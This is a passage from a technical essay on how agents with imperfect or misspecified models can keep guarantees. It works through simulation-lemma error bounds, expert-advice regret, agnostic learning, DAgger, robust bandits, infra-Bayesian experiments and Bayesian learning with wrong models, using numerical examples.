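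Under a rule from Zhu and colleagues, the agent adopts a change that its model recommends only if the predicted gain exceeds an allowance for error in the model plus another for error in estimating the gain. In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10 to 0.30 per cent over 11,520 requests.

The harder problem is finding δ, which an agent can't calculate from its models. Observing the results of its usual actions may not help either. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent whose model predicts that every action will fail, so it always takes the same one. That action does fail, so the agent's predictions are always correct, but it never discovers that another action often succeeds. An agent that has always kept to the status quo is in the same position.

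Testing the action itself does help, at a price. For one action with two outcomes, their formula puts the true distribution within

√((2 ln 2 + ln(4/α))/(2n))

of the observed frequencies after n trials, with probability at least 1 − α. Getting this below 0.0185 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 8,500 trials, and tolerating half the error takes four times as many. At an accident rate of 2 per cent, 8,500 trials would cause about 170 accidents, so they only make sense where accidents are cheap.

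### How errors grow over many steps

Now suppose a plan lasts H steps, and that at each step the model's prediction of what happens next is within ε of the truth, whatever has happened so far. Imagine running the truth and the model side by side, arranged so that they produce the same outcome as often as possible. At each step they part with probability at most ε, so they are still together at the end with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. The distance between the two distributions over whole histories is therefore at most

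1 − (1 − ε)^H.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this is 0.63. A machine with a 1 per cent accident rate reaches exactly that figure if it is perfectly safe according to the model, because the true chance of at least one accident in a hundred uses is 63 per cent and the model's estimate is zero.

If a hundred-step plan ends in a single payoff of 4 or −100, an error of 1 per cent per step can lower the plan's value by 0.63 × 104, or about 66. To protect a margin of 1.92 over the whole plan, the error per step has to stay below about 0.02 per cent.

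When rewards arrive at every step, an early error can cost more than a late one because it can spoil all the steps that follow. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, consider rewards between 0 and 1. If the model has the rewards right, their bound on the error in a plan's value is

H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε.

With ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.44 over ten steps and 36.6 over a hundred, so a plan ten times as long can have an error more than eighty times as large. When εH is small, the bound is close to εH²/2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the H² factor using a learner that copies an expert. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if it never recovers, it forfeits all H − t + 1 remaining steps.

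These results build on the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent exploring an unknown environment. If a model has the right states and its transition probabilities and average rewards are all accurate enough, a policy earns nearly the same in the model as in the environment. An error of order (x/(NTG))² in each of those numbers is small enough to get the policy's value right to within x, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps that matter and G the largest possible return over those steps. Their agent counts a state as known only once it has visited the state often enough to reach that accuracy.

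In the discounted form, a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its size, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let r be the largest error in expected reward. Writing V_m(π) as before for the value of policy π under model m, the lemma becomes

|V_T(π) − V_m(π)| ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and no error in the rewards, the right-hand side is 99, and no policy can be worth more than 100. With ε = 0.02 it is 198, which is no limit at all. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their corrected bound is

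1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or 49.7 for ε = 0.01. This is still half of the largest possible value, and a simple machine reaches it. According to the model, the machine earns 1 at every step for ever. In truth it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of breaking down for good. The model values it at 100, but it is worth 50.3.

An actual environment attains this bound, so better mathematics alone can't improve it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from what developers train the model to get right.

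### What slows the growth

A more detailed bound from Zhu and colleagues shows which environments are more forgiving. If the model has the rewards right, the error in a policy's value is at most the sum over all steps t of

ε_t × span_t.

Here ε_t is the average error in predicting the next state, along the path the policy actually takes. The span is the difference in value, according to the model, between the best and worst states the agent could be in next. Landing in the wrong state matters only as much as the states differ in value. If a machine can break down for good, its working and broken states differ by all the remaining rewards, so the total grows with the square of the horizon.

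The span is small when the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Under the best policy, being in the wrong state then loses at most about D steps' worth of reward, so the total loss grows like εDH instead of εH². Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko (2014), in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for a learner whose models may all be approximations. They call D the diameter, and they bound the error in the best long-run average reward by ε(D + 1) per step. Their ε limits both the error in rewards and twice the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.01 and D is 5, the error is at most 0.12 per step. They also construct environments in which the error exceeds εD/56, so any general bound must grow with D. For the machine that breaks down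 for good, D is infinite, and the long-run error is the whole reward however small ε is. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), the diameter likewise replaces 1/(1 − γ) in a bound on how accurately the best achievable value can be estimated from samples.

The agent must also know how to recover from its mistakes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that, with a suitable algorithm, a learner's total error over T steps is of order Tε if it can recover from a mistake in one step, kTε if recovery takes k steps, and T²ε if it can never recover. But a learner that only copies recordings of an expert can reach T²ε even when recovery is possible in one step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) measures how recoverable mistakes are with a parameter μ. Its bound for a learner that gets help from the expert while acting grows with μH, so it is linear in the horizon H when μ stays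 small.

An agent with only constant-rate models fails in the same way on the overheating machine, because it never lets the machine rest. The example also shows why the error has to be measured in the states the policy reaches. The 1 per cent model is exactly right about the first use but wrong by seven percentage points about the eighth, so an engineer who tested only a cold machine would find no error.

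Short memory also helps, because an error does no more harm once its effects have faded. Kearns and Singh show that for undiscounted rewards, the accuracy a model needs depends on how long a policy's average reward takes to settle near its long-run level, not on how long the agent goes on acting after that. The ordinary accident machine has no memory, since every use starts afresh. If the true rate is 5 per cent instead of 2, the loss over a hundred uses is 100 × 3.12, or 312. Treating the hundred uses as one decision with a range of 10,400 would give a useless bound of about 9,900.

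A reversible status quo limits the damage in much the same way. If the agent can return to it from any state with a loss of at most c, a wrong prediction loses little more than c, provided no harm done in the meantime is permanent. Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that reconsiders at every step. The agent departs from a reference policy only where departing once and then returning to that policy has a predicted gain larger than the allowance for error. If the allowances are valid in every state the agent might reach, its expected value is never below that of the reference policy. The agent can therefore judge each departure separately, without trusting the model's forecast of a long sequence of departures. This doesn't help if the first departure can do severe, permanent damage.

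### Losses without a limit

If there is no worst outcome, R is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing for any δ above zero. A better proof wouldn't help, because moving one millionth of any model's probability onto a loss of L lowers the expected value by at least about L/1,000,000, and L can be arbitrarily large. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a closed formula for the worst case within a given total variation distance, but only for a compact set of outcomes, on which a continuous loss always has a maximum. Kearns and Singh also assume a limit on average rewards, which they consider necessary for any result that holds after a finite time.

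A designer can cap the losses by treating all losses above some level as equally bad. The bound then applies to the capped losses, and the real ones may be far larger.

Another way to measure distance is the *chi-squared divergence*. For each outcome, it squares the difference between the two probabilities and divides by the model's probability, then it adds up the results. Extra weight on an outcome that is rare under the model therefore counts heavily. If the divergence is d, the expected value falls by at most √d times the standard deviation of the outcomes under the model. De Bock shows that this bound is exact for small enough d on a finite set of outcomes. The bound holds whenever the standard deviation is finite, even if there is no worst outcome. For the 2 per cent model and a truth of 5 per cent, d is about 0.0459 and the standard deviation is 14.56, which gives a drop of 3.12, as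 before. But for the fire, the divergence is infinite, as is the relative entropy.

Zhu and colleagues also give a version that uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures both how much probability has to move and how far. This version works if nearby states have similar values. That condition can fail at a cliff edge, where a car one metre short of the edge has a very different value from a car one metre past it.

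### Accurate values and a bad planner

Suppose the model gives every policy a value within ε of the true one. An agent that picks the best policy according to the model then loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy available because, as Lobel and Parr point out, it can overrate its own choice by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. This argument assumes that the agent chooses the policy with the highest predicted value.

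Zhu and colleagues prove that no such limit holds for other planners. In their example, three actions have true rewards of 0, 0 and c. The model is correct except that it gives the first action a tiny positive reward ε instead of 0. The planner takes the second action if the model predicts a positive reward for the first, and otherwise takes the third. With a perfect model it would earn c, but with this one it earns 0, however small ε is. Nobody would build exactly this planner, but a program that switches to another procedure when a reading crosses a threshold can fail in the same way.

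The unanimity rule also has a threshold. Suppose an action gains 1,000 under one model, which is true, and 0.001 under another. The agent takes the action. If the second model's figure were −0.001 instead, the agent would keep to the status quo and miss the gain of 1,000. It would still do no worse than the status quo, but a change of 0.002 in one model would have raised its regret by 1,000.

Accurate predictions about current behaviour offer even less protection. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, one action always succeeds and the other always fails, but the model predicts the reverse. The model still correctly estimates the average reward of an agent that picks each action half the time. But if the agent uses the model to improve its policy step by step, each step makes the policy worse.

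Zhu and colleagues propose a check on the plan that works however the planner arrived at it. The agent takes the proposed policy and the status quo as fixed and compares their predicted values, allowing for the error in each. In the three-action example, suppose the status quo is the third action, worth c. If the planner proposes the second, which has a predicted value of 0 under the model, the proposal fails the check and the agent keeps the third. The check can't supply a good option that the planner never proposed.

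## What can be promised without assuming that the set contains the truth?

The bounds so far assume that the true environment is in the set or within a known distance of it. Without either assumption, the agent can still make unconditional promises, but they either rule out most actions or compare the agent with something easier to match than the best action for the true environment. If these promises are too weak, the designer can add a small assumption, that the true environment fits some partial description of the world.

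### At least as good in every state

Let a *state* settle everything that matters to the result except the agent's choice, such as whether it rains. Write a(ω) for the value of an action in state ω and s(ω) for the value of the status quo. If any distribution over the states may be the true one, then

E_P[a] ≥ E_P[s] for every distribution P

if and only if a(ω) ≥ s(ω) in every state ω. To prove this, suppose first that a is at least as good in every state. Any weighted average of its values is then at least the same weighted average of the values of s. Now suppose that a is worse in some state, and let P give that state probability 1. Then E_P[a] is below E_P[s].

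The accident example fails this test, because the action loses 100 in the accident state and the status quo loses nothing. Acting only rarely doesn't help. An agent that acts with probability one in a thousand still loses 0.1 on average if an accident is certain.

The earlier weather example passes because the action is better in both sunshine and rain. But even this promise assumes that the list of states is complete and the payoffs are right. If hail is possible but not listed, the action may be the worse option.

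The test becomes harder to pass if the agent's choice affects what happens. A state must then specify what would happen under each option. If every combination is possible, the action's worst result must be at least as good as the status quo's best result. In the weather example, the action no longer passes, because it could lead to rain and a result of −10 in a state where the status quo would have led to sunshine and a result of 9.

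Keeping the status quo always passes, however bad the status quo is, because s(ω) equals s(ω). If the status quo is no operation, a patient who refuses the operation passes but may die of the untreated disease. The accident example doesn't show this problem because it sets the value of the status quo to 0 in every state.

An agent that knows its largest possible loss can still limit the stakes. By the same proof, an action is never more than η worse than the status quo in expectation if and only if it is at most η worse in every state. If gains and losses shrink in proportion to the size of the machine, a machine one hundredth the size can lose at most 1, but it also gains only 0.04 when all goes well.

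### Keeping up with the best expert

A low-regret promise does not compare the agent with the truth. In *prediction with expert advice*, N experts each answer yes or no in every round, the agent gives its own answer, and then it sees which answer was right. The experts can be models, people or fixed rules. Even an adversary who knows how the agent works may decide which answers are right.

Suppose first that one of N experts never errs. An agent using the *halving algorithm* follows the majority of the experts who have been right every time so far. Whenever the agent errs, at least half of these experts erred too, and the agent drops them. The perfect expert always stays, so the agent makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is 10 for N = 1024.

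If no expert is perfect, the algorithm can drop all of them within 11 mistakes and have none left to follow. An obvious fix is to start again with the full list. In each complete pass through the list, the algorithm makes at most 11 mistakes and every expert makes at least one. If the best expert makes m = 50 mistakes, there are at most 50 complete passes and one unfinished pass, so the algorithm makes at most 560 mistakes in total.

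The *weighted majority algorithm* does better by never dropping anyone. Each expert starts with weight 1, the agent follows the side with more weight, and it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. When the agent errs, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to three quarters of its previous value or less. After M mistakes by the agent, the total is at most N(3/4)^M. The best expert alone still has weight (1/2)^m, so

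(1/2)^m ≤ N(3/4)^M.

Taking logarithms gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ N), approximately.

An agent that doesn't randomise can't, in general, get the factor on the best expert's mistakes below 2. If one expert always says yes, another always says no, and an adversary always makes the correct answer the opposite of the agent's, then the agent is wrong in every round, but one of the experts is wrong in at most half of them.

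The agent can do better by picking an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, provided the adversary can't foresee the pick. If experts holding a share F of the total weight are wrong in some round, the agent errs with probability F and the total weight is multiplied by 1 − F/2. Comparing the total weight with the best expert's weight, as before, shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most 2(m ln 2 + ln N).

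| Method, with N = 1024 | Most mistakes if m = 0 | Most mistakes if m = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | no guarantee |
| Halving with restarts | 10 | 560 |
| Weighted majority | 24 | 144 |
| Random choice by weight (expected) | 13.9 | 83 |

Dropping the assumption of a perfect expert therefore weakens the guarantee only a little when the assumption is true. With weighted majority, the bound rises from 10 mistakes to 24, but the agent still has a guarantee at m = 50.

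These agents have to answer every time, unlike the KWIK learners described earlier, which may say "I don't know" but may not guess wrongly. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, treat always answering and never erring as two ends of one scale. With 1,024 noiseless rules, one of them perfect, a learner that never errs may need to say "I don't know" 1,023 times, while one that always answers may make 10 mistakes. A learner between these extremes could answer only when fewer than one in 32 of the surviving rules disagree with the rest. If it errs, at most 31 rules survive, and from then on it answers only when they are unanimous. It therefore makes at most one mistake and says "I don't know" fewer than 150 times.

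### Why low regret is not safety

The best expert may still predict badly. If the best of 1,024 experts is wrong in 400 of 1,000 rounds, the weighted majority bound allows 988 mistakes.

One remedy is to make the status quo an expert. Let the experts in the accident example be "act" and "stay". For gains with a range R, a standard version of the random method has an expected total within

R√(T ln N / 2)

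of the better expert's total after T rounds. With R = 104 and two experts, this is about 6,122 for 10,000 uses, or 0.61 per use. For a million uses it is 0.06 per use. Since "stay" earns 0, the agent's long-run average can't fall far below the status quo, whatever the true accident rate is and however it changes.

This promise is unconditional, but it allows a loss equal to about 61 accidents in the first 10,000 uses. It also assumes that whenever the agent stays, it finds out whether acting would have caused an accident. If the fire with a loss of 10,000 is possible, the bound is about a hundred times larger.

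Irreversible mistakes cause a more serious problem. Suppose a machine earns 1 per round when the agent runs it gently. Running it hard earns 2 once and breaks it for good. An agent that runs it hard in the first round earns 2 in total. In the expert bounds, "always gentle" is scored on the history that actually occurred, in which the machine is broken from the second round on, so it gets only 1. The agent's regret is therefore −1, even though an agent that had always run the machine gently would have earned 1,000 over 1,000 rounds.

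One correction is to compare the agent with what each policy would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start. Cohen and Hutter's example of two doors, one of them a trap, shows that no agent can always keep this kind of regret low. Even without traps, the agent learns less per round than it would with expert advice, because it sees only the results of the policy it follows. With expert advice, after every round the agent sees how all N experts did, and regret grows with √(ln N), which is about 2.6 for N = 1024. If the agent sees only the result of its own choice, regret can grow with √N, which is 32 for the same N.

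An *agnostic* guarantee assumes nothing about the environment and compares the agent with a given class of strategies, or policies. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes such guarantees as usually unattainable in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards over many steps. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers policy classes with bounded *spanning capacity*, a measure of how many different situations and actions the policies in the class can reach. For some of these classes, the number of samples an agent needs still grows faster than any polynomial.

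### "I don't know" with imperfect models

A less ambitious approach allows the models to be wrong and requires only predictions about as good as the best model permits. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) adapts the KWIK framework to this goal by allowing a nonzero approximation error.

The change is harmless in a simple case. Suppose there are N models, there is no noise, and the best model is within a known distance D of the truth on every input. The learner keeps each model that has been within D of every answer seen so far. The best model therefore always survives. If the highest and lowest surviving predictions are at most 2D apart, the learner predicts their midpoint, which is within D of the best model's prediction and so within 2D of the truth. If they are further apart, the learner says "I don't know" and sees the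 answer. The answer can't be within D of both extremes, so at least one model is removed. As in the standard case, the learner says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

With infinitely many models, the learner may need far more answers before it can predict. Suppose the models are the lines y = θx for every slope θ, and the inputs lie between 0 and 1. If one line is exactly right, the answer to a single nonzero input determines its slope. But suppose the truth can differ from the best line by up to D at any input, and the learner may predict only when it is sure to be within 3D. Suppose also that every answer so far has been 0, the largest input so far is x, and the next input is 3x.

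The lines with slopes D/x and −D/x both fit all the answers so far to within D. At 3x, these lines have values of 3D and −3D, and the true answer may be D further from 0, at 4D or −4D. No prediction is within 3D of both, so the learner must say "I don't know". The answer may be 0 again, and the next input may again be three times as large. An adversary who starts with a small enough input can repeat this any number of times, so there is no limit on how often the learner must say "I don't know" in a problem that previously needed it only once.

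Szita and Szepesvári likewise find that learning can be substantially slower in their framework, even for simple problems. They also prove that an efficient model learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. In the standard framework, this works because the agent treats anything its model can't predict as if it gave the highest reward. The agent then either gets nearly as much reward as possible or reaches something unfamiliar and learns from it, which can happen only a limited number of times. Seeking out the unfamiliar helps the agent learn quickly, but it is unsafe because the agent may fall into a trap.

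Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this extension largely theoretical. It requires knowing quantities such as the distance between the real system and the model class, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the complexity of the class. The simple case above also requires a value for D, and if the designer sets it too low, the learner may delete its best model.

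### Fitting the model where the agent goes

Ross and Bagnell's own method doesn't need to know the distance in advance. They start from a common failure in which an engineer fits a model to data about a system and computes a policy, but the policy takes the system into situations that are rare in the data, where the model may be badly wrong. The model may even predict good results in these situations, which makes the computed policy more likely to lead there.

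Their algorithm, an extension of an earlier method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), alternates between acting and fitting:

1. It computes a policy that is good according to the current model.
2. It collects new data from the real system, half of it by running this policy and half from a fixed *exploration distribution*, such as situations that a human expert gets into.
3. It updates the model on all the data so far and starts again.

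Step 3 uses a low-regret method, like those for expert advice, to choose the model, so the chosen models together fit the data nearly as well as the best single model in the class.

Let J be expected total cost, with future costs discounted by γ per step, and let C be the range of costs in one step. The best policy that the algorithm finds satisfies, for every other policy π′,

J(learned) ≤ J(π′) + q + c × γC/(1 − γ)² × (e + r).

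Here q is how far the planner falls short of π′ on average, according to the models. The mismatch c is the largest ratio, over all situation-action pairs, of how often π′ meets the pair to how often the exploration distribution does. The modelling error e is the average error of the best model in the class on the data collected, where error means twice the total variation distance. The last term, r, is the average regret of the model-fitting method, which approaches zero with more rounds.

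With enough data, only e, the error from misspecification, remains. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can cost more than 10. If the best model has an average total variation error of 0.001, then e is 0.002, and the last term approaches 0.18c. Against a policy with c = 5, this adds at most 0.9. A policy that often goes where the exploration distribution never does has an infinite c, so the bound gives no comparison with it.

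If the algorithm fits a model only once, to data from the exploration distribution, the bound replaces c with the average of two mismatches, one for π′ and one for the learned policy. Nobody knows the second mismatch in advance. If it is 500, the bound allows an extra cost of about 45 for the same error. This is above the maximum of 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter. In one task, the helicopter had to hover even though its controls took effect one step late. No model in the class could represent this delay because the models used only the current state. DAgger learned to hover with all three exploration distributions they tried, while fitting a model once gave good results with only one. DAgger's policy eventually did better than the expert controller that supplied some of the data.

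The guarantee is that either the method finds a good policy or no model in the class has a low error on the data. The second result is useful because it gives the designer a reason to look for a better class, though in a noisy system it can be hard to tell a poor model from an unpredictable environment. The guarantee does not cover the learning phase, when the algorithm has to try out its early policies on the real system, so a helicopter could crash while learning without violating the bound.

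### Descriptions that leave gaps

Standard guarantees assume that some model in the set is right in every detail, while agnostic guarantees assume nothing about the environment. An intermediate assumption is that some *incomplete description* of the environment is true. Such a description constrains the environment without fixing every probability, and the environment may do anything within those constraints.

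Kosoy and Pathak motivate this with agents that have to learn about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. If Alice uses a strategy that does well against everything in the class, that strategy may lie outside it, which would make Bob's assumption about her false. Adding her strategy to the class may not help, because doing well against the larger class may require yet another strategy.

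An incomplete description can also deal with the overheating machine, even if the agent doesn't know that heat causes the accidents. Suppose the description limits the accident probability to at most 2 per cent for the first two uses after a rest and places no limit on later uses. In the worst case this allows, a third use in a row is certain to cause an accident. A maxmin agent therefore uses the machine twice and then rests, which guarantees a value of 3.84 every three periods. The true value of this policy is 4.88.

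Learning which description is true can be much easier than learning everything about the environment. An example of Kosoy's involves a slot machine with an arm for every number between 0 and 1, where each arm always pays the same amount. Three versions of the problem differ in what the agent may assume:

- If the payoffs form a polynomial of degree d or less, then d + 1 pulls reveal the whole curve.
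- If the payoffs can form any function at all, pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others, and no method is sure to get close to the best one.
- If the payoffs never fall below some unknown polynomial of degree d or less, the agent can aim for the highest payoff that any correct lower bound of this kind guarantees.

For straight lines, the last version takes two pulls. Suppose arm 0 pays 0.2 and arm 1 pays 0.6. A line that never exceeds the payoffs is at most 0.2 at one end and 0.6 at the other, so its highest point is at most 0.6, which arm 1 already pays. Arm 0.37 might pay 0.95 without the agent ever finding out, but by pulling arm 1 the agent still earns at least as much as any such line could guarantee. For higher degrees, Kosoy suggested repeatedly pulling the arm where the most optimistic lower bound consistent with the results so far peaks. She expected this to converge quickly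 but had not derived a rate.

### The cost of computing

Kosoy and Pathak study *robust bandits*, which turn this idea into a general problem. A bandit problem is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses an arm and sees the result. Each hypothesis h assigns to every arm x a set h(x) of possible distributions over results. In each round an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm. The guaranteed value of an arm is

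v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[reward],

and V_h is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. Regret after T rounds is T × V_h for the true hypothesis h, minus the agent's expected total reward. If average regret goes to zero, the agent earns at least V_h on average in the long run, as if it had known the true description from the start.

They give an efficient learner for one family of these problems. Arms and results are points in balls, reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the arm to the average result. The equations can leave some parts of the average result open. In simplified form, the learner works as follows:

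1. It keeps a region of the combinations of arm and average result that it currently considers possible.
2. It chooses the arm with the highest worst-case reward within this region and plays it repeatedly.
3. If the average result falls outside the region, it enlarges the region and chooses again.

If the average stays inside the region, the arm's reward is at least as high as the learner expected. If the average falls outside, the learner has learned something new, which can happen only about log T times. The learner never has to learn about things the adversary could do but never does.

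A first version, with blocks of fixed length, has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, while a second, which ends a block as soon as the results look wrong, has regret of about √T. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 10,000 for the first version and 1,000 for the second. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T.

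Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. One such change, natural for problems like the accident example, is to replace the ball of results with a simplex, the shape formed by all ways of dividing probability among a finite list of outcomes. The calculation is trivial with two outcomes but can become infeasible as the list grows. The difficulty is mostly in planning, since even an agent that knows the true description may be unable to compute the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy and learning is still hard.

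### Experiments with incomplete descriptions

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and acting with incomplete descriptions of the environment. An infra-Bayesian agent can assign ordinary probabilities to some possibilities and consider only the worst case for others. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small version of such an agent and compared it with Bayesian agents, which average over all possibilities.

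In one experiment, an unknown mechanism chose new success probabilities for two arms at every step. The first arm's probability stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent might pull either arm, depending on its prior. Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors that put all the weight on one extreme case, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

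Whether the infra-Bayesian agent does well depends on how regret is defined. By Kosoy and Pathak's definition, its regret is never positive, because it earns at least the 0.4 that the description guarantees. But if the first arm keeps succeeding 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the agent can earn 0.3 less per step than the better arm would give. It will never switch, because the mechanism might change as soon as the agent switched.

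In another experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was the 0.7 arm, but considered the worst case for whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected value. Regret is measured against the best policy for the actual world.

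| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The worst-case agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The arms differ by 0.4 in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times and almost never risked the better one.

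Every agent in this experiment considered both kinds of world possible, including the Bayesian agent that thought risky worlds unlikely. The results therefore show what happens when a well-specified set has the wrong weights. In the two-interval experiment, the probabilities always stayed within the stated limits, so neither experiment put the truth outside the agent's descriptions.

Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem. In their version, an open box always contains 1, and a closed box contains 10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. A model with fixed box contents can't represent this environment, because the contents depend on the agent's policy. But the agent knew all the rules and the predictor's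 accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

Aryal and colleagues restricted their program to problems in which the state doesn't change and to small sets of hypotheses, and they note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time. Kosoy and Pathak point to separate work in which Alexander Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for some problems with many steps but don't show that an agent can compute its choices efficiently.

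### If no description fits

These guarantees, too, hold only if the truth satisfies at least one of the agent's descriptions. Otherwise V_h has no true hypothesis to refer to, and the regret bound does not apply. Suppose the first arm in the two-interval experiment succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The agent keeps pulling the second arm and gets half of its supposed minimum.

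A designer can ensure that some description always fits by adding one that allows everything. In the slot machine with infinitely many arms, this is the line at height 0, if payoffs can't be negative. That line is always a correct lower bound, but it only guarantees a payoff of 0. Adding it doesn't weaken a robust bandit learner's guarantee when a better description is also true, because the regret bound holds for every description that the environment satisfies. When no other description fits, the agent is guaranteed only the worst-case result of the option whose worst case is best. In the accident machine, that option is to stay.

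## What happens when an agent whose models are all wrong learns from data?

A fixed set of wrong models can still protect an agent, because an action has to look good under all of them. An agent that learns may lose this protection, because it drops the models that fit the data worst. An action may then look good under all the remaining models only because the models under which it looked bad are gone.

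### Which models survive

Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of the weights of two models m and m′ after n observations x₁, …, xₙ is their prior ratio times

exp(Σ ln(m(xᵢ)/m′(xᵢ))).

If the observations are independent draws from the truth T, the average log-likelihood ratio of m to m′ approaches R(T‖m′) − R(T‖m). So if m is closer to T than m′ is in relative entropy, its weight relative to m′ grows exponentially, even when both models are wrong.

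Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior weight ends up on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy. There may be several such models, and Berk gave an example in which the weight never settles among them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which it settles on a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the weight also gathers near the closest models in much larger sets of models, and worked out what determines how fast this happens.

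Relative entropy ignores payoffs, so the closest model can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the true accident rate is 5 per cent, and the machine also has a light that is red 70 per cent of the time and has nothing to do with accidents. Model A is right about the light but puts the accident rate at 1 per cent. Model B is right about accidents but puts the chance of a red light at 50 per cent. A's relative entropy is 0.041 and B's is 0.082, so the odds of A over B typically grow by a factor of about 60 every 100 uses. The agent comes to trust A because it better predicts the irrelevant light, and so takes an action that loses 1.2 each time.

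The same thing can happen when accidents are the only thing the models predict. With a true rate of 5 per cent, the relative entropy is 0.0163 for the 2 per cent model and 0.0167 for the 10 per cent model, so if the agent watches someone else run the machine for long enough, the 2 per cent model gets almost all the weight. The agent then acts and loses, although the 10 per cent model would have blocked the action. This happens for every true rate between 3.85 per cent, where the action breaks even, and about 5.03 per cent, where the two models are equally close. Only the first figure depends on the payoffs, so there is no reason to expect the two to coincide.

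### Watching a fair coin

Suppose an agent has two equally weighted models of a coin, which put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The coin is fair. Someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.2 on tails. The bet's expected value is −0.32 under the first model, +0.12 under the second, and −0.1 under the true probability.

Under the unanimity rule, an agent that keeps both models refuses the bet. It would also refuse any other losing bet on a single flip, because a bet that is favorable under both models is also favorable under any mixture of them, and a fair flip is an even mixture of these two.

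But suppose the agent first watches some flips and then keeps only the smallest set of models that holds over 95 per cent of the weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If D is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the odds are 1.5^D. A lead of 8 either way is enough to drop a model, because 1.5^8 is about 26 and 95 per cent of the weight corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. After 10,000 flips D has a standard deviation of 100, so the agent keeps both models only if it has seen between 4,997 and 5,003 heads. In about 94 per cent of runs it has one model left. In half of those runs it is the 0.6 model, and the agent accepts the bet, expecting to gain 0.12 but losing 0.1 on average. If the same bet is also offered on tails, the agent accepts one of two losing bets in 94 per cent of runs.

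A stricter requirement delays this but doesn't prevent it. The table includes the 99.99999 per cent share from the example for Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem.

| Flips watched | Runs with one model left, 95% share | Runs with one model left, 99.99999% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 97% |

The lead at which the agent drops a model depends on the logarithm of the weight it is willing to ignore, while the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, the losing model has less than one part in 900 billion of the weight in about half of all runs.

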